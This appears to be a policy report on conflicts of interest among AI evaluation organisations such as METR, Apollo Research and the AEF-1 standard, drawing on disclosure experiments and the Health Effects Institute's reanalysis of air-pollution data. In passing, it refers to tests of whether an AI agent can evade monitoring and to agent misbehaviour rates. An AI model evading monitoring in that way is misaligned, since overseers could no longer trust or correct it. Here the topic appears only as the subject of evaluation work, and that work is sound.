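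Every safeguard raised the average for the partnership with Kellogg's, but none raised it to the level of the partnership without the company. With no safeguards, the gap was about 1.35 points in each experiment. The arm's-length contract closed about a third of that gap. Open data closed about a quarter of it in the first experiment and about half in the second. The differences between safeguards may well be due to chance, and the researchers warn against ranking them.

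Adding safeguards beyond the first did little. In the second experiment, partnerships with Kellogg's scored 0.41 points higher with one safeguard than with none. Those with all three scored another 0.15 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps one safeguard was enough to convince people that the researchers took the problem seriously. Or people who thought Kellogg's would get around one safeguard may have thought the same about three.

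The phrase "little influence" in the title seems slightly too pessimistic. The researchers point out that safeguards explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, but people also differ in their general trust of companies and scientists, which no safeguard could be expected to change. A safeguard that recovers a third of the lost trust is worth having if it costs little, even though it can't make people trust company-funded research as much as research with no company involved.

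Safeguards made no clear difference when the only partners were Purdue and the Union of Concerned Scientists. People already expected that research to be fair, so the safeguards had little suspicion to reduce. If the public sees philanthropists the same way, an evaluator will gain little public trust by announcing a firewall against them, even if the firewall does protect the work. Officials who distrust the donor's campaign might respond more, but the experiments did not test this.

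Real readers may also respond less than these participants did. The researchers excluded anyone who could not remember the partners or the safeguard, and many readers of an AI evaluation will never look at its funding rules. Besley and colleagues chose trans fats because the subject was not very political, and they expected weaker effects on more political subjects. AI has become political, and someone who already thinks effective altruists control the field may see a firewall as public relations.

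However, participants read only a few sentences about each safeguard and never saw it work. People who watch a procedure in practice might trust it more. The Gray Sheet's *FDA CoI Policies For Advisory Committees Viewed As Fair, Credible* describes a study in which members of the FDA's advisory committees and people who attended their meetings generally thought the agency handled conflicts of interest fairly. Both groups had chosen to take part, so they may have trusted the agency from the start.

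### How disclosure can make advice worse

*The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, points out that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure costs little and lets people decide for themselves how much to trust advice, but it can also change what advisers say.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Participants guessed how much money was in each jar and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but each got advice from another participant who had looked at it closely. The experimenters paid some advisers more when the guesser was accurate and others more when the guesser guessed high. They told some guessers how their adviser was paid.

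Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested $20.16 if the guesser didn't know about their incentive and $24.16 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) gives two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is moral licensing, in which advisers may feel less obliged to protect people once they have warned them. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers overstate their advice because they expect people to discount it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

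Guessers who know that an adviser wants a high guess still don't know whether to subtract two dollars or ten. Don Moore says in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that people who depend on experts have a hard time working out what a disclosure means, and he concludes that it would be better to remove conflicts than merely to disclose them. Cain and Banker add that a number can influence people even when they know it was picked at random. A warning beside "80 per cent of attacks succeeded" may therefore do little to reduce the figure's influence on readers.

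Cain and Banker describe experiments by other researchers in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation over several rounds, when people could punish bad advice, or when advisers had a professional duty to put clients first. They argue that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. Some advisers knew the narrow range in which the true value lay and still gave advice outside it, so the next round's guesser could be almost sure that they had lied. Cain helped design the coin-jar experiment and so has his own work to defend, but the objection is a good one, because real advisers can usually claim, often truthfully, that they believed their advice.

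Most disputed choices in AI evaluation are deniable in this way, including Hollin's choice between misbehaviour rates of 15 and 7.5 per cent. If Hollin's staff expect readers to discount the report because of Doyle's campaign, they might feel justified in leading with the higher rate, which would be strategic exaggeration that no reader could prove.

However, the incentive in the coin-jar experiment was much stronger than Hollin's. Its advisers earned more for each high guess, while Hollin's staff get no bonus for an alarming report. They also publish under their own names and would lose standing if other researchers showed that they had exaggerated. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a later coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and they argue that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This only partly applies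 to AI evaluators. They want readers to trust them, but they also compete for AI companies' cooperation and donors' money, and a reputation for accuracy is only one of the things that help them get either.

So disclosure alone probably wouldn't make Hollin much more biased, but it isn't a reason to relax other safeguards. Cain and Banker think the most serious danger is that an organisation may feel it has dealt with a conflict by disclosing it.

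### When people follow advice they distrust

Sunita Sah, with Loewenstein and Cain, found that disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. Suppose a doctor recommends a procedure and mentions that she earns a fee for performing it. Her patient may trust the recommendation less but find it harder to refuse, because refusing now looks like accusing her of greed. In the experiments that Cain and Banker summarise, the pressure eased when people could decide away from the adviser or had another excuse for saying no.

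Someone who reads an evaluator's report alone is under little pressure of this kind, but a private briefing can create it. If Hollin's director tells a senator's adviser about Doyle's donations and then recommends a licensing law, the adviser may hesitate to ask about the donations, particularly if the two expect to meet again. The director would remove most of the awkwardness by sending the disclosure in writing beforehand and not asking for an answer at the meeting.

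Disclosure can also make an adviser seem more honest. The Incidental Economist cites studies in which patients trusted their doctors more after the doctors disclosed a conflict of interest. METR's frank account of how its dealings with AI companies affected its pilot may likewise lead some readers to trust it more. But an organisation can be open about a conflict and still be biased by it, so that frankness is not evidence that the influence was small.

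### When disclosure punishes good work

The coin-jar advisers whose incentives the experimenters disclosed gave bad advice, so the guessers were right to distrust them. But some people with conflicts of interest give good advice, and disclosure can make readers distrust that too. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, call this loss of trust the disclosure penalty. The altruistic signal comes from advice that goes against the adviser's own interest. Disclosure can increase trust in such advice, because people can see that the adviser gave something up.

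Under this account, readers who know about Doyle's campaign have a reason to doubt a Hollin report that a new agent can evade monitoring, even if the tests were excellent. The same readers have a reason to put more trust in a Hollin report that the agent is safer than the last one. RAND's experiment on biological attacks, which had reassuring results, could have gained credibility in the same way.

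Readers can make this adjustment only if they know what the donor wants. "Hollin receives funding from Margit Doyle" means nothing to someone who has never heard of her. That reader needs to know that she owns Norwell shares and is campaigning for a licensing law, and ideally how much of Hollin's budget she provides. The amount seems to affect people's reactions, since a 2017 paper by Besley and colleagues cites research in which larger financial conflicts reduced trust more.

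The penalty may affect experts less. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, a medical journal, with 838 peer reviewers and 1,480 submitted papers. They showed some reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withheld them from others. The two groups' average ratings of overall quality differed by only 0.04 on a five-point scale, which could easily be chance.

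The reviewers did not penalize authors for disclosing conflicts, which is good for honest authors but raises doubts about how well reviewers can correct for bias. A reviewer who judges a single paper on its merits cannot see the trials that a company did not publish. The disclosure was a hint that such trials might exist, and the reviewers seem to have ignored it.

Fear of losing readers' trust can also discourage evaluators from disclosing their funding. When disclosure is voluntary, the evaluators that reveal the most give critics the most to quote. Anyone can cite Transluce's income from Anthropic employees because Transluce published the figure. An evaluator that depended just as much on such income but didn't publish the figure would escape that criticism. Readers should not assume that a long list of disclosed ties is worse than a short one until they know how much each evaluator has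 left out.

### Polls about AI evaluators

The main polls on independent oversight of AI show strong support for it in principle. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent of Americans favoured mandatory "independent safety standards" for AI developers, even if these slowed development. In a 2025 poll by Fathom, a non-profit, 56 per cent said they would trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails for AI. Fathom also found that 67 per cent of respondents had a positive impression of independent verification organisations and 70 per cent thought them an important first step in AI safety governance.

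Quinnipiac, a university, runs its own polls. Fathom promotes IVOs, so it was polling on an idea that it wanted legislators to adopt. Its figures may still be right, and the Quinnipiac poll points in the same direction. But few people know what an IVO is, so respondents' answers probably depended heavily on how Fathom described one. Fathom's poll is a small example of the problem AI evaluators have when they share funders with advocacy groups, because an organisation with a policy aim produced evidence that supports the policy.

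Both polls also described the standards or experts as "independent". People who support independent oversight might not consider METR or Epoch AI independent after reading about their donors, and critics of those donors could agree with every statement in the polls. Strong support for independence might even make a funding dispute more damaging, because people care so much about the quality that critics say is missing.

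Researchers could settle much of this with a fairly cheap experiment. They could give everyone the same summary of an AI evaluation and vary only the sentence about funding. One version would name no funder, and the other four would name the AI company, a philanthropist with no known position, one who campaigns for licensing, and one who campaigns against regulation. If ratings were as spread out as those in the trans fats experiments, about 170 people per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The five versions would need about 850 people, fewer than took part in either of the 2019 experiments. The experiment would be worth repeating with legislative staff, and with both alarming and reassuring findings.

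### What to expect for donors with a cause

Until someone runs that experiment, the best guess is that a donor's campaign reduces the general public's trust in an evaluator less than payment from an AI company would. People in Besley's experiments were suspicious mainly of the profit motive, and a group that campaigns on policy made the research look fairer to them. A donor who also holds AI shares would probably lose much of this advantage, because people can easily see shares as a profit motive. Doyle's stake in Norwell may therefore reduce public trust in Hollin more than her licensing campaign does.

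Officials are likely to react more strongly to the campaign. Doberstein's experiment suggests that they judge research partly by the author's political reputation, and a well-known donor could give Hollin such a reputation even with no part in writing its reports. An official who supports licensing might trust Hollin more because of Doyle, while an opponent might dismiss it. Averages would hide this, since equal gains and losses would cancel out. Hollin could keep a respectable average rating and still lose the trust of the legislators its findings might have persuaded.

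## What do AI evaluators' conflict-of-interest rules cover?

AI evaluators' published conflict-of-interest rules mainly cover ties to AI companies. They cover pay and shares fairly well, jobs and family less well, and donors hardly at all.

### METR's test of outsiders' trust

According to the summary on its website, METR mitigates conflicts "where possible" and discloses "any unmitigated conflicts" in its report on the company. A conflict therefore doesn't stop METR from assessing a company or automatically exclude the conflicted person from the work.

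The policy also contains the reasonable-outsider test that Bak-Coleman applied to donors. METR staff first write down any potential conflicts among the "staff working on the risk assessment" and how those people contributed, then ask whether an outsider would trust the assessment less.

This test can catch ties that no list would mention, and it takes account of what each person did. Suppose a researcher at Hollin, the invented evaluator, shares a house with a Norwell engineer. Few readers would mind if she only drew the charts, but many would if she decided which of an agent's ambiguous actions counted as misbehaviour. But Hollin's staff would have to guess how outsiders would react. Experiments on disclosure suggest this is hard, since doctors in different studies reacted quite differently to similar company funding.

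The wording also limits the test to staff, so METR could complete it without considering the donors who worried Bak-Coleman. METR has a separate rule against gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, but that rule doesn't cover donors who invest in those companies or campaign for new laws.

METR (2026) explained that under its confidentiality policy, it sorts information, including information about its policy work and funding, into six levels that run from public to "internally siloed". Outsiders can't judge a funding tie that METR has classified as confidential. The policy isn't evidence that METR hides a donor, and some secrecy could even help, because researchers who don't know about a pending gift can't try to please the giver.

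### Apollo Research's four rules

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four rules:

- Apollo Research does not accept work if the pay is "contingent upon the outcome of our work".
- It does not accept "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. They can pay it only through the evaluation contracts.
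- It recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in an organisation from the evaluation of that organisation.
- It does not accept work that would lead to "a misrepresentation of our research or research results".

Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price, whereas METR refuses money from AI companies. A fixed fee removes any bonus for a lenient report, but Apollo Research still has a reason to want the next contract. METR's rule stops a company from adding a grant meant to win favour on top of a fee.

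The recusal rule is firmer than METR's policy because someone with a financial interest has to step aside, however outsiders might react. But it covers only financial interests, so a researcher could presumably evaluate a close friend's work, or test a company she had spent years campaigning against.

None of the four rules covers donors or investors that Apollo Research doesn't evaluate. A fund that owned a tenth of Norwell could buy part of Apollo Research without breaking the rules. Apollo Research now has outside investors, and knowing what else they own would help readers.

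The rules also leave a gap on publication, because the fourth rule forbids misrepresenting results but does not require publishing them. Apollo Research starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share the work more widely must justify it. Apollo has a good reason for this, since some findings could help people misuse AI. But Oostrom's work on drug trials shows that honest results can still mislead readers if unfavourable ones stay unpublished.

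### AEF-1 and the evaluator in job talks

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so evaluators are largely regulating themselves. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR used it for the report on its pilot with four AI companies.

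Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the system provider (the company whose AI system is being tested) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The checklist has items on particular conflicts, including whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

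In a critique published on 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman objects to the word "simultaneously" because an evaluator could answer no even if a staff member had left the company the week before, had just finished consulting for it or held a job offer from it. The journal PNAS, by comparison, considers competing interests relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

His best example comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment and disclosed the talks anyway.

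Bak-Coleman is right that the checklist question is too narrow. The general duty in section 2.4 is broad enough to cover job talks, and METR behaved as though it did, but a general duty relies on evaluators to notice conflicts themselves. Bak-Coleman points out that Tom Cunningham, who had left OpenAI to join METR, worked on the pilot report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his old job. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its system card for the model GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. A checklist question about the past four years would have covered both cases.

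Talks about a future job are arguably more worrying than a past job, because the reward is still to come. The project was also small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's staff time at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, so one evaluator could have done a large share of the work. Under METR's own test, a reader would need to know what that evaluator did.

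It is hard to tell which way the talks might have biased the result. A high estimate would have made Anthropic's technology look impressive two weeks before its stock market listing and supported its chief executive's warnings about the pace of AI. But it would also have suggested that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its own report. An evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic might not have known whether to choose a high or low number, but could still have avoided embarrassing future colleagues.

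### Competitors and relatives

Bak-Coleman's second objection is that section 2.2 rules out control by the company under test but not by its competitors. For example, OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic and would have a reason to want harsh findings. He is right about the wording. Section 2.4(3) requires the evaluator to disclose any shares that a competitor owns in it, so readers would learn of that kind of tie, but AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator.

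The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines. They treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant, and a panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, a company that Anthropic invested in in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public information shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An investment alone would call for disclosure, and AEF-1 already requires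 that if Anthropic still holds the shares.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, goes further than the earlier AEF-1. It calls for embedded evaluators not to be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which would exclude an evaluator controlled by a competitor of the company being evaluated. AEF-1 could exclude such evaluators too if the Forum added the same words, though the Forum would need to say how large a stake counts as ownership.

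The third objection concerns family, friends and colleagues. AEF-1 specifically covers shares that a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant owns directly. Bak-Coleman imagines an AI company founder who gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal this.

The objection seems fair, and a real case from the Hugging Face investigation is harder than his invented one. A question about a spouse's shares would not cover the seat that an investigator's husband later took on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The general duty to disclose might apply to siblings, housemates and board seats, but evaluators would have to decide how close a tie must be to require disclosure. In a small field where many people know each other, disclosing every friendship would make the important ties hard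 to spot. Evaluators could reasonably limit disclosure to relatives, partners, housemates and recent close colleagues who work on the system under test.

### The terms of METR's access to Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

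Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October, while this work was under way. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not veto publication. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

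Anthropic could, however, redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

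These terms were better than those of the pilot earlier in the year, when a company could have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing. But a ban on vetoes protects an evaluator's conclusions more than the evidence behind them, and METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In a reply quoted by Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive.

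The Forum's letter recommends allowing only a "time-limited redaction process" to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's stated reason might well qualify as intellectual property, but a right to redact "any non-public information" is much wider than the letter recommends. A time limit would at least let other researchers check METR's reasoning later.

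METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR used figures from the private version of the same report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

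### The fear of not being invited back

Bak-Coleman's fourth objection is that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's interest in future access. An evaluator may soften a report because it wants the company to give it access again. METR has admitted that similar pressure influenced the design of its pilot. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include financial and operational independence from it. Unlike Accenture, METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it would struggle to claim operational independence while it relies on Anthropic for data, interviews and free tokens.

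A disclosure rule can do little about this, because every evaluator of a private AI system needs the company's cooperation. The Forum's letter says companies should not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering conclusions, and it proposes protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after a dispute. Both would help, but a company that doesn't renew an agreement can always say it wanted different expertise.

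One episode is evidence against this fear. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, which had argued that the risk of a model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR agreed because of other evidence, but wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. METR also prepared an updated review in response to Anthropic's planned corrections, published both versions and recommended that people read the original. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

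The episode shows that an evaluator can criticise Anthropic in public and still be welcome there afterwards. It doesn't show that METR never holds back, because the public wouldn't know if METR had softened a criticism out of fear. Companies could reduce the pressure to soften criticism by agreeing in advance to several years of access, with only a short list of reasons for ending it early.

### Donors who own AI shares

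Bak-Coleman's last objection is that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical case, the founder's father invests in the AI company, and the father's charity then funds the founder's evaluation organisation. He says the checklist has no specific question that would reveal the father's investment.

This gap affects METR. Its list of supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund but mentions neither Jaan Tallinn, who finances the fund, nor his investment in Anthropic. Readers of the November assessment who checked that list would not learn that a METR donor had a financial interest in Anthropic. Tallinn's known contribution is small, but readers cannot consider its size unless they know about it.

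The general duty in section 2.4 could cover such a stake, since a donor's shares in the company under test are a potential conflict of interest. AEF-1 could have evaluators report what they know about any large donor's holdings in AI companies, and disclose when a donor declines to tell them, without forcing donors to publish their finances. Transluce already publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI company employees, which suggests the work is manageable.

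Bak-Coleman also complains that about a third of AEF-1's 39 references are to its authors' own work, and that the standard ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. His objections about recent jobs and competitors are the easiest to address, since each needs only a few extra words. The Forum has hardly had time to reply to his criticism.

### Donors' campaigns and evaluators' own policy work

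None of these rules specifically covers a donor who also funds advocacy. Apollo Research's rules concern money from the organisations it evaluates, and METR's test concerns its staff. The Forum's letter deals with AI companies' ownership, business and retaliation, so a donor who threatened to cut off an evaluator's funding would not break any of its conditions.

The closest thing to such a rule is again AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. If Hollin published an alarming report in the same month as a vote on the licensing law Margit Doyle was campaigning for, her campaign would be relevant on any sensible reading. But Hollin's director could sincerely decide that Doyle's opinions had nothing to do with how the tests were run, and fill in the checklist without mentioning her.

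The rules also cover little of evaluators' own policy work, which can create a similar conflict without any donor. Apollo Research sells evaluations and has a governance team that makes recommendations to governments. Apollo's *Our current policy positions* describes meetings with officials from the EU, Britain, Singapore and the United Nations, and advice on governance frameworks "underpinned by evaluations". In September 2026 its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* called public assessments by outsiders "urgently needed", and less than seven weeks later Apollo signed its agreement with OpenAI.

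People who think evaluations are important will naturally both run them and argue for them, but they also have a reason to find risks that make evaluations look necessary. Apollo Research's norms say that its policy proposals should be "justifiable" and grounded in its research. This standard covers the quality of the proposals but does not separate the people who write them from the people who run the tests.

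METR has a different version of the problem, because when it assesses an AI company it may be judging an approach it designed. It developed an early approach in which companies strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and many companies have since adopted policies based on that idea. METR also employs policy staff, one of whom signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. The letter is itself advocacy, because its signatories call for conditions like those it sets out to be "standardized, codified, and enforced". The other signatories include the head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations.

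Epoch AI takes the simplest approach to its own policy work: it says it does not lobby or recommend policies. Outsiders can easily check this promise, but it keeps evaluators from recommending policies to legislators, who often understand the dangers less well than they do. The promise also doesn't cover the policy work that Epoch AI's largest donor funds elsewhere.

Kalkar and colleagues offer one explanation for the lack of rules. They argue that ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. A researcher who owns Norwell shares can report how many she has and sell them, but one who believes that AI threatens humanity can't quantify that belief or give it up before running a test. Excluding everyone with strong views would also remove many of the people who know most about the subject, and those who remained might have views they had not noticed.

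The argument is convincing for beliefs but less so for shared funders. Nobody can measure how much Doyle fears AI, but her grants to the licensing campaign have dates, amounts and recipients, just as her Norwell shares do. Hollin could disclose those grants, keep her out of choosing its tests and set its publication dates before it knew the results, without asking anyone what they believe. To limit the influence of its staff's beliefs, Hollin would need checks on the work itself, such as having the same trials scored separately by people who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

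## What makes research funded jointly by industry and government credible?

In 1980, American vehicle makers and their regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit that takes money from both and lets neither run the research. The two sides often argued about how much harm exhaust does, and each had reason to distrust studies that the other had paid for. HEI is still working 46 years later. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also combined public and industry money, in a trial of moderate drinking that it abandoned in 2018 after four months. Both arrangements put an intermediary between the companies and the scientists, so the intermediary alone can't explain why only HEI lasted.

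### How HEI separates sponsors from research

EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) gives HEI's purpose as "independent and impartial science" on urban air pollution. Congress also hoped that HEI would reduce "adversarial disputes" over data. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), written at Congress's request, examines HEI's success in doing so, along with its controls and the credibility of its research. HEI's first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had removed, and he had a strong reputation for resisting pressure.

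The Health Effects Institute (HEI) typically receives "balanced funding" from EPA and the vehicle industry, according to its *HEI Sponsors*. Twenty-four companies contributed in 1986, and HEI's annual report for 2025 lists 19. The companies pay towards a programme of research, and HEI's own committees decide which studies to fund.

A board of directors governs HEI. HEI Energy's *Our mission*, which covers HEI's research on oil and gas, promises a board "not affiliated with sponsors". In 2025 the directors included professors of public health, an environmental lawyer and a former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Health Effects Institute's *About HEI* does not state who appoints the directors, which is a serious omission. If both sponsors must approve each director, neither can fill the board with its allies. If sitting directors choose their successors, the sponsors have less power,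 but the board could come to favour one school of thought with nobody to correct it.

Two committees of scientists select, supervise and review HEI's studies. The Research Committee invites proposals, gets outside experts to assess them, chooses which to fund and supervises the studies. The board approves the awards after checking how the committee chose. Once the scientists finish, the Review Committee examines their report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the report. The two committees had no members in common in 2025. People who picked a study and worked with its scientists for years will naturally want it to succeed, so it helps to have others judge it.

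HEI must also produce a report on every study it funds, according to the copy of its federal grant record on HigherGov, a database of government awards. That should prevent the kind of selective publication that Oostrom found in drug trials.

Sponsors have the most influence when the Health Effects Institute (HEI) sets its research priorities. HEI does this in a five-year plan after consulting EPA, the companies that support it, and others, and the grant record describes the plan as identifying the sponsors' research needs. HEI's claim to "complete autonomy in setting its research priorities", in its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), therefore seems too strong. Sponsors have much less influence at publication. HEI published that report, on the most important dispute it has handled, without review by EPA or the companies.

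HEI does not take positions on policy. It reports what pollution does to people and leaves others to decide how much to allow, though reporting evidence can be hard to distinguish from advocacy. Its 2025 annual report describes a study which found that national exhaust rules had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, and says this adds to the evidence "in support of such regulations". That describes the finding reasonably, but a car company's lobbyist might call it advocacy.

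### The fight over the Six Cities data

In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. The death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. In 1995 a study using American Cancer Society (ACS) data on 552,138 adults in 154 cities reported a difference of 17 per cent. Both studies linked the deaths to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. EPA relied partly on both when it set new national limits on fine particles in 1997.

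Critics suspected that the researchers had not properly accounted for smoking or lack of exercise. Others thought that a few years of pollution readings could not represent people's exposure over decades. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists pressed EPA to get the data released, and EPA pressed Harvard and the ACS. But the researchers had promised confidentiality to more than half a million participants. They could not publish the data without breaking that promise, and opponents could accuse them of hiding something if they refused to share it.

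In April 1997 James Ware, a dean at Harvard's school of public health, offered HEI access to the data for an independent reanalysis. The ACS later made the same offer. HEI was a sensible choice because it had already organised a reanalysis of studies on pollution and daily deaths on similar principles.

### Finding people whom both sides could accept

HEI's board appointed nine scientists, led by Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute, to oversee the project. It excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies and considered how close and recent other candidates' ties to the original researchers were. It did not automatically exclude people who had expressed opinions about EPA's limits, but looked at what they had said and their tone.

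Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts like those the reanalysis would test. Including them probably made the result harder to dismiss, since critics could see that people who shared their concerns had supervised the work. Vedal also belonged to the Review Committee, which later organised the peer review. If he had taken part in both, supervision and review would not have been separate.

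In June 1997, 75 people, including the original researchers and some of their critics, met to discuss what the reanalysis should cover. HEI then advertised for a team, and 13 applied. The panel assessed the applicants' expertise, then looked for three kinds of conflict of interest: research designed to support a position on the limits, close ties to the original researchers, and authorship of EPA's own review of the science. Checking for the first could have excluded allies of either side. Checking for the other two could have excluded people likely to defend the original studies or EPA's use of them. The board approved a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

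Under a written agreement of March 1998, the original researchers kept ownership of their data. Krewski's team could use it in a secure computing facility and had to return or dispose of its copies afterwards. The original researchers answered technical questions and could comment on the results, but did none of the reanalysis. HEI agreed to describe all the methods and results publicly while protecting the participants' identities.

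METR had less freedom than Krewski's team because Anthropic had a right to redact, whereas the Harvard and ACS researchers got space to comment in the same volume as Krewski's results. The reanalysis of their data also shows that an independent check is possible when records are confidential. Readers never saw the participants' records, but Krewski's team did, and it had no stake in the original findings being right.

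An advisory board with experts from industry, government, universities and non-governmental organisations commented on the plan for the analysis and on early progress. HEI also presented the plan for public comment in April 1998. People could therefore object to a method before they knew whether its result would suit them. However, the team later cut some analyses and expanded others, depending partly on what data it could get.

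### What Krewski's team found

The team first audited a sample of the original data and repeated the original calculations. The relative risk (the death rate at the highest pollution level divided by the rate at the lowest) was 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with 1.26 in the original, and 1.18 for the ACS study, compared with 1.17. The auditors found a few errors in how the researchers had coded or included participants, but these made no material difference.

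The figures were so close because Krewski's team had used the same data and methods. The match showed that the original researchers had calculated properly, but it did not address the criticism that their methods were wrong. The second half of the project was a harder test. The results barely changed when the team added information on physical activity, lung function and marital status, or when it used a new set of pollution measurements for the ACS cities.

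Some of the other changes weakened the link. In the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially when the team accounted for the general fall in particle levels during the study, though it stayed statistically significant. In the ACS data, it weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, and again when they included sulphur dioxide, which was itself linked to deaths.

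Krewski's team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. The reviewers agreed, but warned that the adjustment for neighbouring cities might have overcorrected. They also wrote that no single study of this type could establish a cause. The published work therefore confirmed the association EPA had relied on, but also gave the companies reasons to be unsure about its size and cause.

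This is good evidence that industry funding didn't secure a favourable answer, but it would be stronger if the sponsors had been power companies. Most sulphur dioxide comes from burning coal and oil in power stations and factories, so vehicle makers could accept a link between sulphur dioxide and deaths fairly comfortably. The link might even have directed attention to other polluters.

### Reactions, and a later dissenter

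HEI wrote in its 2025 annual report that the reanalysis was "applauded as a landmark". HEI was describing its own work, so what the parties did afterwards is more informative. The vehicle makers kept paying. HEI's other supporters in 2025 included the American Petroleum Institute and ExxonMobil, whose industry also has a lot to lose from limits on pollution. Douglas Dockery, who had led the Six Cities study, spoke about the reanalysis at HEI's conference that year. The companies evidently thought HEI was worth supporting, though none of this shows that they liked the result.

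HEI's 2009 extended analysis of the ACS study confirmed the risk from fine particles and suggested that they might increase deaths from heart disease much more than previously thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

Some opponents were never persuaded. In 2018 EPA proposed to restrict its use of studies whose underlying data the public could not examine, reviving the demand of 1997. In a comment supporting the proposal, Enstrom (2018) wrote that his reanalysis of the ACS data had found "no robust relationship" between fine particles and total deaths, and that nobody had identified errors in that reanalysis.

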